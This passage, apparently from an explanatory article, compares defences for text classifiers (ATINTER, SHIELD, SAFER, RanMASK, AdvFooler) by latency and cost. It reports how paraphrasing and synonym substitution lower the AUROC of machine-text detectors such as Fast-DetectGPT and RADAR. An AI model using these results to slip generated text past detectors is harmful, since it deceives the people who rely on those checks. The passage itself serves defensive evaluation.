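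The sample seems to have been unusually easy, since Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on the full collection was between 0.73 and 0.85, depending on the language model it used. But the paper's main experiment used far more texts and supports the same conclusion. Shill and Nandi applied each attack to both human and machine texts, as a rewriter in front of a detector would. The AUROC of one version of Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.83 to 0.73 when both kinds of text were paraphrased, and to 0.77 when about a fifth of the words were replaced with synonyms. The AUROC of RADAR, a detector trained on labelled examples, fell from 0.87 to 0.79 with paraphrasing but only to 0.85 with synonyms.

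A rewriter that learns to recover the original text, rather than produce another version of it, might do better. ATINTER does this, as does a 2025 method mentioned by Shill and Nandi, which trains a model to undo paraphrasing. Its developers reported a 22% gain in AUROC.

### Delay and computing power

Gupta and colleagues measured an average delay of 95 milliseconds per text for ATINTER, compared with 22 for SHIELD, a defence that retrains part of the classifier and needs no rewriter. SAFER was the slowest defence they tested. A person waiting for a message to appear wouldn't notice 95 milliseconds, but processing a million texts one after another would take about 26 hours with ATINTER and 6 with SHIELD.

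The 95 milliseconds are presumably for the standard ATINTER, which has 220 million parameters. The 3-billion-parameter version gave much better protection on SST-2, but it would take longer to rewrite each text, and Gupta and colleagues needed a larger graphics processor for some of their experiments with it. They suggest saving time with models that edit only parts of a text or generate all the words at once.

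Voting over many versions of a text is slow because the classifier has to process every one. In Hoang and colleagues' test, BERT took 75 seconds to classify the IMDB test set. RanMASK and SAFER, which both use voting, took 1,752 and 1,772 seconds, more than 23 times as long. AdvFooler, which adds noise inside the classifier, took 77 seconds.

A company that buys classification from another provider can't add noise inside the model, because it has no access to the inner layers. It can still rewrite texts before sending them, but it pays to classify each version. At Google's current price, classifying 1,000 short texts costs $1, so classifying 25 versions of each and taking a vote would cost $25.
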